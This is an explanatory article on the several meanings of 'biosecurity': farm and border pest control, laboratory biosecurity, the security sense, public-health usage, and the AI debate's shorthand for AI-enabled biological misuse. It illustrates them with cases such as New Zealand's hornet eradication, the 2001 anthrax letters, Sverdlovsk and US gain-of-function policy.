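# What "biosecurity" means, and why the word is ambiguous in debates about AI and biological risk

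## Five meanings of one word

Biosecurity is a general name for measures against harm from living organisms and the poisons they produce. Who needs protecting, and from what, depends on the speaker. A pig farmer who makes visitors disinfect their boots practises biosecurity, and so does a company that checks its customers before selling them made-to-order DNA. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often use the word more narrowly, to mean preventing someone from using an AI system to start an epidemic on purpose.

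Writing for the general public can easily mix these meanings. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wrote *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) for her newsletter, Your Local Epidemiologist, and the website Portside republished it on September 18, 2026. She begins with human extinction, reporting that one AI researcher had put the chance of it by 2030 at over 10%. She asks whether such talk is accurate or a ploy to create hype ahead of a share sale, and guesses that the truth is somewhere in the middle. She is more interested in where biosecurity risk meets superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. She begins that discussion by calling biosecurity "a massive field", with threats ranging from a natural virus or an antibiotic-resistant bug to a toxin altered to be more potent.

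Much of the article is careful. Jetelina points out that these threats differ in how likely they are, with or without AI, that viruses are seldom both very deadly and very contagious, and that people would still need to do physical work in a laboratory even if they could get knowledge faster. But her subject changes several times. The 10% is a guess about AI as a whole, not about disease. The "massive field" includes infections that nobody intended. Jetelina then turns to deliberate misuse, with five case studies from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, about users whose work bore on biological weapons. She also lists more affordable health care among AI's benefits, though that has little to do with biosecurity. A reader who remembers the 10% from the opening could easily mistake it for the odds of an AI-made plague.

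### Some basic terms

A pathogen is a microorganism, such as a virus, bacterium or fungus, that can cause disease in humans, animals or plants. A toxin is a poison that comes from an animal, plant or microorganism, or that chemists synthesize. Both definitions follow *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks that drew on advisers from more than 30 countries. Jetelina's altered toxin could poison people but could not start an epidemic, because toxins don't multiply inside a host and pass to another, as many pathogens do.

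Disease outbreaks may be natural, accidental or deliberate. A natural outbreak needs no human error or intent, as when a virus passes from wildlife to people. An accidental outbreak starts when a pathogen escapes from people who work with it, for instance through an infected laboratory worker. In a deliberate outbreak, someone releases a pathogen to cause harm, as in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. *What is Biosecurity*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, describes how those attacks spread concern about the subject across the West.

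The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) warns in *Biological weapons* that investigators of a suspicious outbreak would struggle to tell whether nature, an accident or an attack had caused it, and adds that there were false accusations of biological weapons use in the twentieth century. Much of the practical work is also the same whatever the cause. A good disease monitoring system helps a country detect an attack sooner and track ordinary infections. Health officials therefore have a reason to want one word for all of it, though police looking for a culprit may want a separate word for attacks.

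The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits its member states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological and toxin weapons. It has 189 member states, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*.

No treaty could ban the underlying science in the same way, because so much of it is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022) applies the term to products of peaceful research that someone could turn to harm with little or no modification. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how the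 virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Knowing how a virus might escape immunity could also help someone make a more dangerous one.

Those protein models are biological design tools, which are AI models that learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design molecules or genomes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude instead run on large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and which answer questions in ordinary language. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced the name "biological design tool" and argued that the two kinds of AI carry different risks. Language models might enable more people to do the kind of harm that only a few experts can do today. Design tools might enable people who already have the skills to do worse harm than anyone can today.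 Together, they might enable more people to do that worse harm. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time.

The two have since become harder to tell apart. Bengio and colleagues report that developers are adding chat interfaces to biological design software so that people without specialist training can use it. Chan and colleagues cite work in which Claude, a language model, designed new proteins to attach to a chosen target, and the proteins passed laboratory tests. The distinction still matters when reading the evidence, because an experiment in which beginners question a chatbot gives little information about how much a design tool could help an expert.

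### Who means what

Scholars have complained about the word for years. *Human security as biosecurity* describes it as "a nebulous term that is hard to conceptualize", and Renault, Humblet and Saegerman (2021), in *Biosecurity Concept*, found several definitions in use. Speakers of many other languages also do not usually separate biosecurity from biosafety, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In English, biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release when people work with biological material.

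Five meanings account for most of what an English-speaking reader will meet.

| Meaning | Who uses it | What it protects | From what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural biosecurity | Farmers, vets, agriculture ministries, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization | Farms, ecosystems and countries | Pests, diseases and invasive species |
| Laboratory biosecurity | Laboratory managers, WHO | Biological material in laboratories | Theft, loss and misuse |
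| Biosecurity in the security sense | NTI, police and defence officials | People, animals and plants | Deliberate misuse of biology to cause harm, but not accidents or natural outbreaks |
| Biosecurity in the broad sense | Many public health experts, pandemic planners | Public health, often with animal and plant health | Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks together |
| The AI debate's shorthand | AI safety researchers, AI companies, journalists who cover them | People, above all | AI-enabled biological misuse: the use of an AI system to help make, enhance or release a harmful biological agent on purpose |

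Examples of the shorthand are easier to find than definitions of it. In *An AI4Chemist's perspective on biosecurity*, a chemist who was exploring jobs in AI safety recalls that people usually responded to a chemistry background with "oh so you're doing biosecurity, right?" Raj Panjabi argued in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that "AI biosecurity" needs more than voluntary safeguards. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, written for the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) set out a plan to defend against engineered pandemics. They expect cheaper bioengineering and better AI to put such pandemics within more people's reach. Chan and colleagues do define the word, in a way close to the security sense, as "primarily" the prevention of deliberate or unauthorized creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents.

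A single publication does not always keep to one meaning either. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines biosecurity broadly, as protection of humans, animals, plants and ecosystems against harmful agents "whether naturally occurring or intentionally introduced". Their chapter on biological risk is about weapons, so someone who looked the word up and then read the chapter might wrongly suppose that it assessed AI's effect on disease in general. Imperial College London's *AI, pandemics and food security* (2026) shows how much the broad sense can cover. Its opening sentence includes AI-designed viruses, the detection of threats in wastewater and the protection of food networks.

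A single event can also fit more than one of these meanings. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says governments should address at least two harms: AI that makes it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and AI that makes it much easier to create new ones. In both cases it includes epidemics among animals and plants as well as people. UNODA lists foot-and-mouth disease and rice blast among the agents that past weapons programmes tried to produce, which is a reason to include animals and plants. If someone used an AI system to start a crop epidemic, a plant-health inspector and an AI safety researcher could both correctly call it a failure of biosecurity.

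### "AI threatens biosecurity", read five ways

On its own, the sentence "AI threatens biosecurity" could express any of five claims. The summary of Edward You's essay *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, opens by mentioning the many discussions of how "artificial intelligence poses threats to biosecurity", and the work he describes in the essay makes his meaning clear. He went to FBI headquarters in 2008 to work on biosecurity policy, and he helped draft the US government's 2010 guidance on synthesis screening, in which a company that makes DNA to order checks each order and customer before shipping. The aim was to prevent bioterror without getting in the way of legitimate research.

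A plant-health inspector would take it to mean that AI makes it easier for pests, diseases or invasive species to reach farms and countries. For example, a port might replace some of its inspectors with image-recognition software, and the software might miss a beetle that the inspectors would have caught. Researchers could test this by comparing border interceptions and new infestations at ports that adopted the software with those at ports that did not, but a chatbot's score on a virology exam would not help them.

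For the manager of a hospital laboratory, biosecurity means protecting the laboratory's samples and data from theft and misuse. WHO's consultation report describes an imaginary case in which such a laboratory finds that vials of a dangerous haemorrhagic fever virus are missing, in a region where criminal gangs work across borders. In this sense, the claim that AI threatens biosecurity would mean that AI helps people steal or misuse what laboratories hold. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) treats AI as one of several emerging technologies that laboratories should consider, and also covers cybersecurity. The news site Health Policy Watch ran its report on the guidance under the headline *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments*. Evidence for the claim would be records of thefts, break-ins and hacked inventories, with some sign that AI made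 them possible. A well-guarded laboratory might be no less secure than before, however much biological information the latest models can provide.

In the security sense, which is You's, the claim is that the defences against deliberate misuse (laws, police work and synthesis screening) work less well now that AI exists. Checking this would require testing the defences themselves, for instance by measuring whether screening still catches the orders it should as design tools improve. AI might also weaken these defences without teaching anyone any biology. Sandbrink mentions that false information from language models could hamper the response to an attack or efforts to identify the attacker.

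As shorthand in the AI debate, "biosecurity" focuses on people who want to cause harm. "AI threatens biosecurity" then means that AI systems give such people real help in making, enhancing or releasing a harmful agent. The test is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other resources they already have. The natural way to measure this is to give one group an AI system and another only the internet, then compare the results. A model's correct answers to hard questions are not enough to show uplift, because the same answers may be in a textbook and a person who has them may still fail in the lab.

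The broad sense is the most demanding of the five, since it makes the sentence a claim about AI's net effect. AI would have to leave the world worse protected against outbreaks of every kind, even after counting the ways it helps. Jetelina mentions faster development of vaccines and treatments for new viruses, and quicker and more confident diagnosis. You thinks that AI's contribution to the solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats. To defend the broad claim, one would need to estimate these gains for natural outbreaks, which happen all the time, and compare them with the change in the risk of a deliberate attack, which is rare but might be far worse. That comparison is very uncertain, and trials of chatbots can provide only one part of it.

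Evidence for one of these claims therefore may not support the next. If AI gives real uplift to would-be attackers, it doesn't follow that the defences as a whole are weaker, because governments might have tightened synthesis screening by more than enough to compensate. The uplift would be even weaker evidence that people are in greater danger from disease overall. The inspector's beetle would be evidence only about ports. Some events would count under several headings. If a thief used an AI hacking tool to get into a laboratory, stole a virus and released it, that would be a failure of laboratory biosecurity, a deliberate attack, and arguably also AI-enabled biological misuse, even though no AI system had explained any biology.

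## Keeping pests and diseases off farms and out of countries

Protection against agricultural pests and diseases is probably the oldest meaning of "biosecurity", though accounts differ on its age. NTI traces one of the first definitions to agriculture in the 1980s and thinks the term is not much older than that. Others date it back nearly a century, to practices for controlling disease in livestock. Part of the disagreement may be about whether to date the practice or the word, since farmers kept sick animals away from healthy ones long before anyone called this biosecurity.

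The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) still described the concept as relatively new in *Biosecurity in Food and Agriculture* (2003), a paper for its agriculture committee. Translators were already having trouble with the word, particularly in Spanish and French. At a meeting in Bangkok that January, delegates from 38 countries recommended that the meeting's report keep the English word in every language, italicized and capitalized. InforMEA, a UN website on environmental treaties, now gives the Spanish as *biocustodia*, which sounds more like guarding laboratory samples than inspecting fruit.

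*Biosecurity principles and components*, one of a set of FAO guides for governments, defines biosecurity as "a strategic and integrated approach" to "analysing and managing relevant risks to human, animal and plant life and health", along with the associated risks to the environment. This includes laws and policies as well as practical work. FAO lists pests, animal and plant diseases, zoonoses (diseases that pass between animals and people), genetically modified organisms, and invasive species (species that people have brought to a new place, where they spread and do damage). It also includes food safety, so pesticide residue on lettuce can be a biosecurity problem under this definition. The agricultural sense is usually narrower and covers only pests, diseases and invasive species.

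### What the law counts as a risk

New Zealand's *Biosecurity Act 1993* deals with "the exclusion, eradication, and effective management of pests and unwanted organisms". With some exceptions, an unwanted organism is any organism that a chief technical officer, a government appointee, believes could cause unwanted harm to human health or to natural and physical resources. Under the Act, organisms include microorganisms and prions (the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease) but not human beings. An organism is legally a "pest" only if an official pest management plan names it, so the same insect could be a pest in one region but not in the next.

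Australia's Biosecurity Act 2015 replaced the Quarantine Act 1908 (Parliament of Australia). The Act generally defines a biosecurity risk as the likelihood that a disease or pest will enter Australia, establish itself or spread there, together with its potential to harm human, animal or plant health, the environment or the economy (Australian Government, 2026). Economic harm alone is enough, so a fly that makes fruit impossible to export is a biosecurity risk even if the fruit is safe to eat.

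Neither definition mentions intent. A traveller who forgets about an apple in a suitcase and a saboteur who smuggles in a plant fungus may both create a biosecurity risk in Australia. Australia's official aim is to reduce biosecurity risks "to a very low level, but not to zero". Getting to zero would require stopping almost all trade and travel, and birds and wind could still carry pests across the border.

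### How the system works

Suppose a company wants to import a new kind of fruit. Officials first do a risk assessment, estimating what pests and diseases the fruit might carry, how likely they are to survive the journey and spread, and how much damage they could do. Officials then decide how to manage the risk. FAO treats this as a separate task, risk management, because it involves weighing the science against economic and social effects and the cost of controls. In New Zealand the result is an import health standard, a set of rules that goods must meet before they enter the country. The rules might require the exporter to chill the fruit for long enough to kill any larvae.

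The assessment matters for trade as well as health. A government could shield its farmers from foreign competition by calling foreign fruit a biosecurity risk. World Trade Organization rules on health measures for food, animals and plants are meant to make this harder. FAO notes that before those rules, countries did not necessarily base their standards on sound and open science.

The Australian Department of Agriculture explains in *Biosecurity legislation* that goods come under biosecurity control once they enter the country's airspace or coastal sea, which generally extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. Officers can assess the goods and require treatment if the risk is too high. They also regulate ballast water, which ships take on for stability and which can carry sea creatures between ports. New Zealand allows approved facilities to hold goods for inspection, treatment, quarantine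 or destruction. Quarantine here means confining anything that may harbour a pest, such as a crate of plants.

Some pests get through anyway, so officials also need to look for them inside the country. In November 2026 a biosecurity team destroyed a nest of red imported fire ants in an industrial part of Sydney after a member of the public reported it (Xinhua, *Second imported fire ant nest detected in Sydney*, 2026). Experts thought the nest could be about a year old. The team began searching the surrounding area and arranged for detection dogs. Officials were still investigating whether the ants came from a nest found two months earlier at a freight facility in the city or had arrived separately.

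If a pest or disease has not spread far, the government may try to eradicate it. New Zealand did this after a dangerous strain of bird flu, H7N6, appeared at an egg farm in Otago in December 2024. Hens foraging outdoors had caught a milder form of the virus from wild birds, and it then mutated in the hens, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Situation update* (2025). The ministry's *Situation update H7N6 bird flu detection Otago* (2024) describes how officials emptied four sheds with room for 160,000 chickens. They buried the birds, eggs and litter in a secure landfill, then had the site cleaned and disinfected. They ran more than 5,600 tests and did not find the virus anywhere else, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025). When a pest or disease has spread too far to eradicate, governments usually try to contain it, for example by restricting the movement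 of animals or plants out of the affected area.

On a single farm, biosecurity is mostly routine. Farmers keep newly bought animals apart until they are confident the animals are healthy, clean vehicles and equipment between sites, limit visitors, and keep wild birds away from feed and water. In *Animal health*, FAO also links better biosecurity to less need for antimicrobial drugs, whose overuse breeds resistant microbes. But these routines can conflict with other things farmers and customers want. Keeping the Otago hens indoors would have made them safer from wild birds, but they would not have been free-range.

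### Hunting hornets in Auckland

In October 2025 a queen yellow-legged hornet turned up in Auckland. The species is common in Southeast Asia and has spread to Europe and the United States. It eats other insects, including honeybees, and fruit growers worried about losing the bees. The insect's life cycle makes it hard to eradicate. The Ministry for Primary Industries' fact sheet *Keep an eye out for yellow-legged hornets* (2025) shows that a queen starts a small nest in spring and her workers build a much bigger one in summer, usually high in a tree. If even one mated queen survives the winter, she can start again the following spring.

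RNZ (2025) reported that by early December searchers had found 31 queens, and officials put the cost of the response at about NZ$1 million a month. The government then committed NZ$12 million to fund it until the end of June 2026 (RNZ, *More funding announced in battle to eradicate yellow-legged hornets*, 2025). The ministry had been setting traps within 5 km of each find but later extended surveillance to 11 km, partly to check that it was dealing with a single local population (*Hornet surveillance zone to expand*). Searchers also used thermal drones, poisoned bait and radio trackers small enough for a hornet to carry.

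The results so far are good. Officials had destroyed 77 queens and 132 nests by September 2026, and nobody had seen a hornet since April, according to the New Zealand Government's *Hornets' eradication response enters crucial phase* (2026). The finds had stayed within a small part of the city's North Shore, as the kiwifruit growers' organisation KVH noted in *Hornet response enters new phase as eradication effort stays on track* (2026). The public sent in more than 18,000 reports, or over 130 for every nest, so most were probably of other insects or of hornets that searchers already knew about.

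If the response spent its whole NZ$12 million, it spent about NZ$90,000 per nest. This figure is a poor guide to value because most of the work is searching, and a single missed nest could let the hornets spread again. The value of the response depends on whether the hornets are gone and how much damage they would otherwise have done. Under international standards, New Zealand can declare eradication only after two years of surveillance without finding any hornets.

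Even a successful eradication may not last. The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other warm-blooded animals. By 1966 the United States had eradicated it by releasing huge numbers of sterile males, which mated with wild females and produced no viable offspring. But the fly returned, and by early November 2026 federal officials had confirmed 116 animal cases across the Southwest, up nearly 55% in about a week (Alice Gibbs, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, 2026). At the end of that month it was still spreading, and there were not enough sterile flies to fight it, according to *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026).

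### Ants, bird flu and attacks on crops

Australian officials consider fire ants a major biosecurity threat, although the ants do not infect anyone. They can damage the environment and the economy, which is enough under Australian law. The other meanings of biosecurity would mostly exclude them. Laboratory biosecurity doesn't apply, because the ants did not come from a laboratory. The security sense and the AI debate's shorthand don't apply either, because nobody has suggested that anyone brought the ants in to cause harm. People who use the broad sense are usually thinking of disease, although someone could stretch a definition that mentions ecosystems to include the ants.

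Bird flu is harder to classify because it can start on farms and then infect people. In October 2026 a child in China's Hunan province fell ill with H9N2, a strain that circulates in poultry, and later recovered. The family kept poultry, and a sample from the child's surroundings tested positive for the same type of virus. The WHO update on the case, quoted in Avian Flu Diary's *Severe H9N2 virus infection in a hospitalized patient without recognized poultry exposure* (2026), lists 190 human cases in the Western Pacific region since 2015, with two deaths. Most infections came from infected poultry or places the birds had contaminated. H9N2 does not yet spread in a sustained way from person to person.

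This is agricultural biosecurity, because protecting the poultry better would also protect the family, and FAO includes zoonoses. It is also biosecurity in the broad sense. It falls outside the security sense, laboratory biosecurity and the AI shorthand, because the virus came from birds and nobody released it or took it from a laboratory. The same is true of the H5N1 infections among dairy workers in Washington State that autumn. One of the workers died, the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026).

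If a bird flu strain began to spread easily between people, keeping chickens away from wild birds would no longer stop it. Many countries would give their health ministries most of the work of controlling it, and some people would stop calling that work biosecurity in the agricultural sense. Australians might still use the word, because their Biosecurity Act also lets officials impose a "human biosecurity control order" on a person who may have a listed disease.

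If someone deliberately released rice blast, a fungal disease, in a rice-growing region, agricultural inspectors would have to identify the fungus, find out how far it had spread and destroy infected plants, just as they would if it had arrived by accident. Their definition of biosecurity covers the fungus whether or not someone released it on purpose. FAO, however, says only that biosecurity "may also include" measures to protect the food supply from terrorists. In the security sense of the word, such an attack is a central case, and finding the attacker matters as much as saving the harvest.

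The broad sense would usually include the attack too, though some people use that sense only for threats to human health. Laboratory biosecurity would cover the attack only if the fungus had come from a laboratory, and the AI shorthand would cover it only if the attacker had used an AI system.

### Where this is the usual meaning

NTI says the agricultural definition is the most common one in many parts of the world, especially places with strong farming sectors and a high threat of naturally emerging disease, such as Southeast Asia. New Zealand has had a minister for biosecurity since 1999, and the current one, Andrew Hoggard, makes announcements about hornets and imported plants.

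In July 2026 his government also announced a four-month pilot of a generative AI tool, under the headline *New AI tool to help develop biosecurity standards* (2026). The tool is meant to help draft import health standards by taking on document-heavy work, while officials keep the key decisions. Someone who follows the AI safety debate might expect that headline to be about rules to stop chatbots from helping to make biological weapons. In *New technology introduced for autumn push in hornet eradication*, the Ministry for Primary Industries describes testing cameras from the University of Exeter that use AI to monitor hornets at feeding traps and help locate their nests. A New Zealand beekeeper who saw a headline about "AI and biosecurity" could reasonably expect to read about those cameras.

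## Safety and security in laboratories

In a laboratory that keeps dangerous microbes, biosafety means preventing people from catching or releasing a microbe by accident, while laboratory biosecurity means preventing microbes from being stolen, lost or misused.

In 2004 two researchers caught SARS at a virology institute in Beijing, and the virus spread to seven other people, one of whom, a researcher's mother, died. That was a failure of biosafety. If one of the researchers had instead sold a vial of the virus, that would have been a failure of laboratory biosecurity, whether or not anyone fell ill.

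According to NTI, WHO was the first to propose the term "laboratory biosecurity", in 2006. WHO defined it as the "protection, control, and accountability for valuable biological materials within laboratories". The word "valuable" extends the definition beyond dangerous germs, since a laboratory might also want to protect a vaccine strain.

The 2024 WHO guidance that replaced this text extends the definition to technology and information, along with the equipment, methods, skills and data that people use to handle biological material. *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to 'severe bioterrorism threat'*, a story from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, suggests that equipment can matter a good deal. Such a sale could be a biosecurity failure under the 2024 definition even if every machine was clean, but arguably not under the 2006 definition, which was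 about materials.

A good rule of thumb is that biosafety is about accidents and biosecurity is about intent, but biosecurity also covers accidental loss. In 2014 a US government scientist found six old vials of smallpox virus that had sat unnoticed for decades in a storage room near Washington. Tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. A biosafety officer would want to know whether the vials could have infected anyone, and a security officer would want to know whether anyone could have taken them. The second concern falls under biosecurity even when nobody meant any harm, because the current WHO definition includes preventing unauthorized access and loss, whether "intentional or accidental".

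### Containment levels, inventories and locks

Biosafety depends on containment, which means putting barriers between microbes and people. *Biosafety and biosecurity approaches to restrain/contain and counter SARS-CoV-2/COVID-19 pandemic* divides these into a primary barrier, the safety equipment, and a secondary barrier, the building. Many countries sort laboratories into four biosafety levels.

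| Level | Typical work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that seldom make healthy adults ill, as in many teaching laboratories | Handwashing, lab coats, no food or drink |
| 2 | Microbes that cause disease but are of moderate danger to staff, such as *Salmonella* | Limited access, and ventilated cabinets for work that could cause splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of doors, air that flows inward, respirators where the work calls for them |
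| 4 | Microbes that often kill and have no good vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets, filtered exhaust air, a shower on the way out |

The right biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US laboratories could run routine diagnostic tests at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. In its 2020 biosafety manual, WHO relies less on fixed levels and asks laboratories to choose precautions after assessing the risk of each task.

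American rules are moving in a similar direction. For nearly 50 years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has built its biosafety guidelines around research that recombines DNA. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed extending them to all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk work. The same policy would then cover someone growing a dangerous unmodified bacterium and someone editing a harmless one, although the precautions would differ.

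Laboratory biosecurity uses other tools, such as an inventory that records what the laboratory has, where it is and who is responsible for it. WHO calls this last part accountability, and asks laboratories to tie specified materials to specific people. If a vial goes missing, somebody should notice, and the person responsible for it should have to explain. Because microbes multiply, inventories of them are harder to keep than inventories of uranium or banknotes.

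Access control uses measures such as key cards, locked freezers and entry logs to keep people away from material they don't need to handle. Staff vetting applies to the people who do need to handle it, and might include checking a candidate's identity, qualifications and criminal record before hiring. WHO's guidance also covers monitoring and supporting staff after they are hired. Someone who passes every check can still run into debt, illness or a grievance years later.

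Safety and security often go together. A laboratory with a clear inventory and well-trained staff will probably have fewer infections and fewer thefts. But they can conflict. A sign on the door naming the pathogen inside helps firefighters and new staff, but it could also help a thief find the pathogen. A security manager may want fewer exits than a safety manager does.

### Why people confuse the two

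Part of the problem is translation. The ordinary German word for both safety and security is *Sicherheit*, so *Biosicherheit* can mean either biosafety or biosecurity. Chinese uses *shengwu anquan* for both, and English writers have called China's 2021 law on the subject a biosecurity law and a biosafety law. In Spanish, *bioseguridad* often means both, but the UN's treaty website translates "biosecurity" as *biocustodia*.

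French has separate terms for biosafety and biosecurity, but they are easy to confuse. WHO's French manuals use *sécurité biologique* for biosafety and *sûreté biologique* for biosecurity, so the word that looks like "security" means safety. The French nuclear industry reverses this usage, with *sûreté* referring to the prevention of accidents. French farmers use *biosécurité* for measures that protect their ducks from bird flu.

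English speakers also disagree about what "biosafety" means. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, an overview of the regulations, found that the word's accepted meanings vary with discipline, linguistic roots and country. WHO and the world animal health body both define it as preventing accidental exposure or release. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, uses it for protecting health and the environment from the products of modern biotechnology, so a shipment of modified maize can be a biosafety matter even when no laboratory is involved. The equivalent in space science is "planetary protection", which means keeping Earth's microbes off other planets and any alien ones off Earth. The overview adds that some people use "biosafety" and "biosecurity" interchangeably.

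"Biosecurity" is used no more consistently. *Characterising Biosecurity Initiatives Globally*, a review of work on livestock, found that the term can even cover infection control and clean water.

Some definitions put one concept inside the other. *Human security as biosecurity* quotes a definition by Zhou and colleagues that treats biosafety and biosecurity as a single thing, a nation's ability to respond to biological threats. The definition lists laboratory biosafety alongside biological warfare and invasive species. *Pathogen Security* explains that the US Department of Defense's "biosurety" program covers both preventing theft and keeping work safe. WHO keeps the two concepts separate but groups them under biological risk management.

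The same people often handle both biosafety and biosecurity. In WHO's glossary, a "biosafety officer" may also be the biosecurity officer, and under its guidance, institutional biosafety committees help review security. WHO's definition of "accident" includes theft that results from negligence. *Biological Risks and Laboratory-Acquired Infections* observes that academics have set out the differences between the two, but that these are harder to draw for someone working at a bench. For example, a technician who locks a freezer is preventing both spills and thefts, and has no practical reason to separate them.

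The distinction matters more after something goes wrong. If an accident infects a worker, the laboratory needs that worker to report it quickly and without fear of punishment. If someone steals a pathogen, the police need to preserve evidence and may have to treat the same worker as a suspect. Workers will probably report fewer accidents if the laboratory handles every accident like a crime.

### The anthrax letters

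In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from, although investigators also relied on other evidence.

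If the FBI was right, this was a failure of laboratory biosecurity, and also an attack in the security sense of the word. Biosafety measures such as better ventilation or protective clothing would not have stopped a trained scientist from deciding to misuse material from work. Locks might not have helped either, because Ivins had permission to be there. Staff vetting and monitoring do address the insider threat, but they are probably the hardest measures to do well, because very few scientists will ever do anything like this, and almost everyone who looks suspicious will be innocent.

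Before the attacks, the US had a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that officials considered especially dangerous. But the rules from the mid-1990s mainly covered transfers between laboratories, so a laboratory that had held a listed agent for years and never shipped it could escape the government's notice. Congress responded to the attacks by passing a broader law in 2002. According to NTI's summary, the Select Agent Program now regulates "possession, use, and transfer" of everything on the list. Laboratories must register, and the FBI checks the people who want access. The program covers threats to animals and crops as well as to people.

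The new rules probably would not have stopped Ivins. His institute would have registered, and with a long government career and no criminal record, he might well have passed the FBI's check. The rules did at least mean that investigators of a future attack would know which laboratories to visit first. In 2012 regulators added continuing assessments of people with access to the most dangerous agents, which fit his case better.

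### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. Livestock had died farther away in the same direction.

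The release was an accident, so it counts as a failure of biosafety. It was not a failure of laboratory biosecurity in the usual sense, because nobody stole the spores and the people handling them had the state's permission. A weapons plant could have excellent laboratory biosecurity if it vetted its staff, counted its stocks and let nothing out, but these measures would protect the weapons.

Sverdlovsk is harder to classify under the security sense of the word. NTI's definition excludes accidents, so the deaths would fall outside it. But a program to make weapons is a clear case of deliberate misuse, and the Soviet Union was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had been in force since 1975. It makes sense to classify the program and the release separately, because calling the whole affair "a biosecurity failure" hides the difference between stopping a government from making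 a weapon and fixing the plant's ventilation.

### When safe handling is not enough

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or enhanced biological property. Much of it is harmless, such as engineering a bacterium to produce insulin. The disputed experiments make a pathogen more dangerous, usually to learn how it might evolve or to prepare vaccines. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a stand-in for people. A US advisory board at first asked the journals to leave out key details. It later supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

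Even in perfect laboratories, with no chance of an infection or a theft, biosafety could not have stopped a reader from using the published papers to do harm. It also would not have settled whether the knowledge was worth having. Supporters argued that it would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics doubted that it would help much, and thought it did not justify even a small chance of causing a pandemic.

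WHO's 2024 definition of laboratory biosecurity covers part of this because it includes information, and WHO's guidance discusses the publication of what it calls high-consequence research. But deciding whether to do an experiment is different from protecting its results. A list of dangerous agents can't settle whether to do the experiment, since the experiment may create something that isn't on any list.

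### The American rules since May 2025

US policy on these experiments has changed several times. The Obama administration paused funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and a 2017 framework replaced the pause. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also required new rules on synthesis screening.

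NIH stopped accepting applications for such research (NIH, 2025), then told its grantees to check their current projects for it by June 30. The White House then missed its own deadline for a replacement policy, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that September. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (US Government, 2026), came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

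The policy classes research as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", for instance to public health, farming or the economy. Federal agencies may not fund this research. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, but only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it will not become the prohibited kind. A scientist whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and report it within 24 hours, and violations can lead to a loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

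The administration wanted clearer rules, and complained in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) that researchers had used "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight. But the new policy moves from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, which requires more judgement. Reasonable scientists could disagree about whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", the policy's test for whether research is potentially dangerous. The advantage is that researchers can't avoid review just because their virus is missing from a list.

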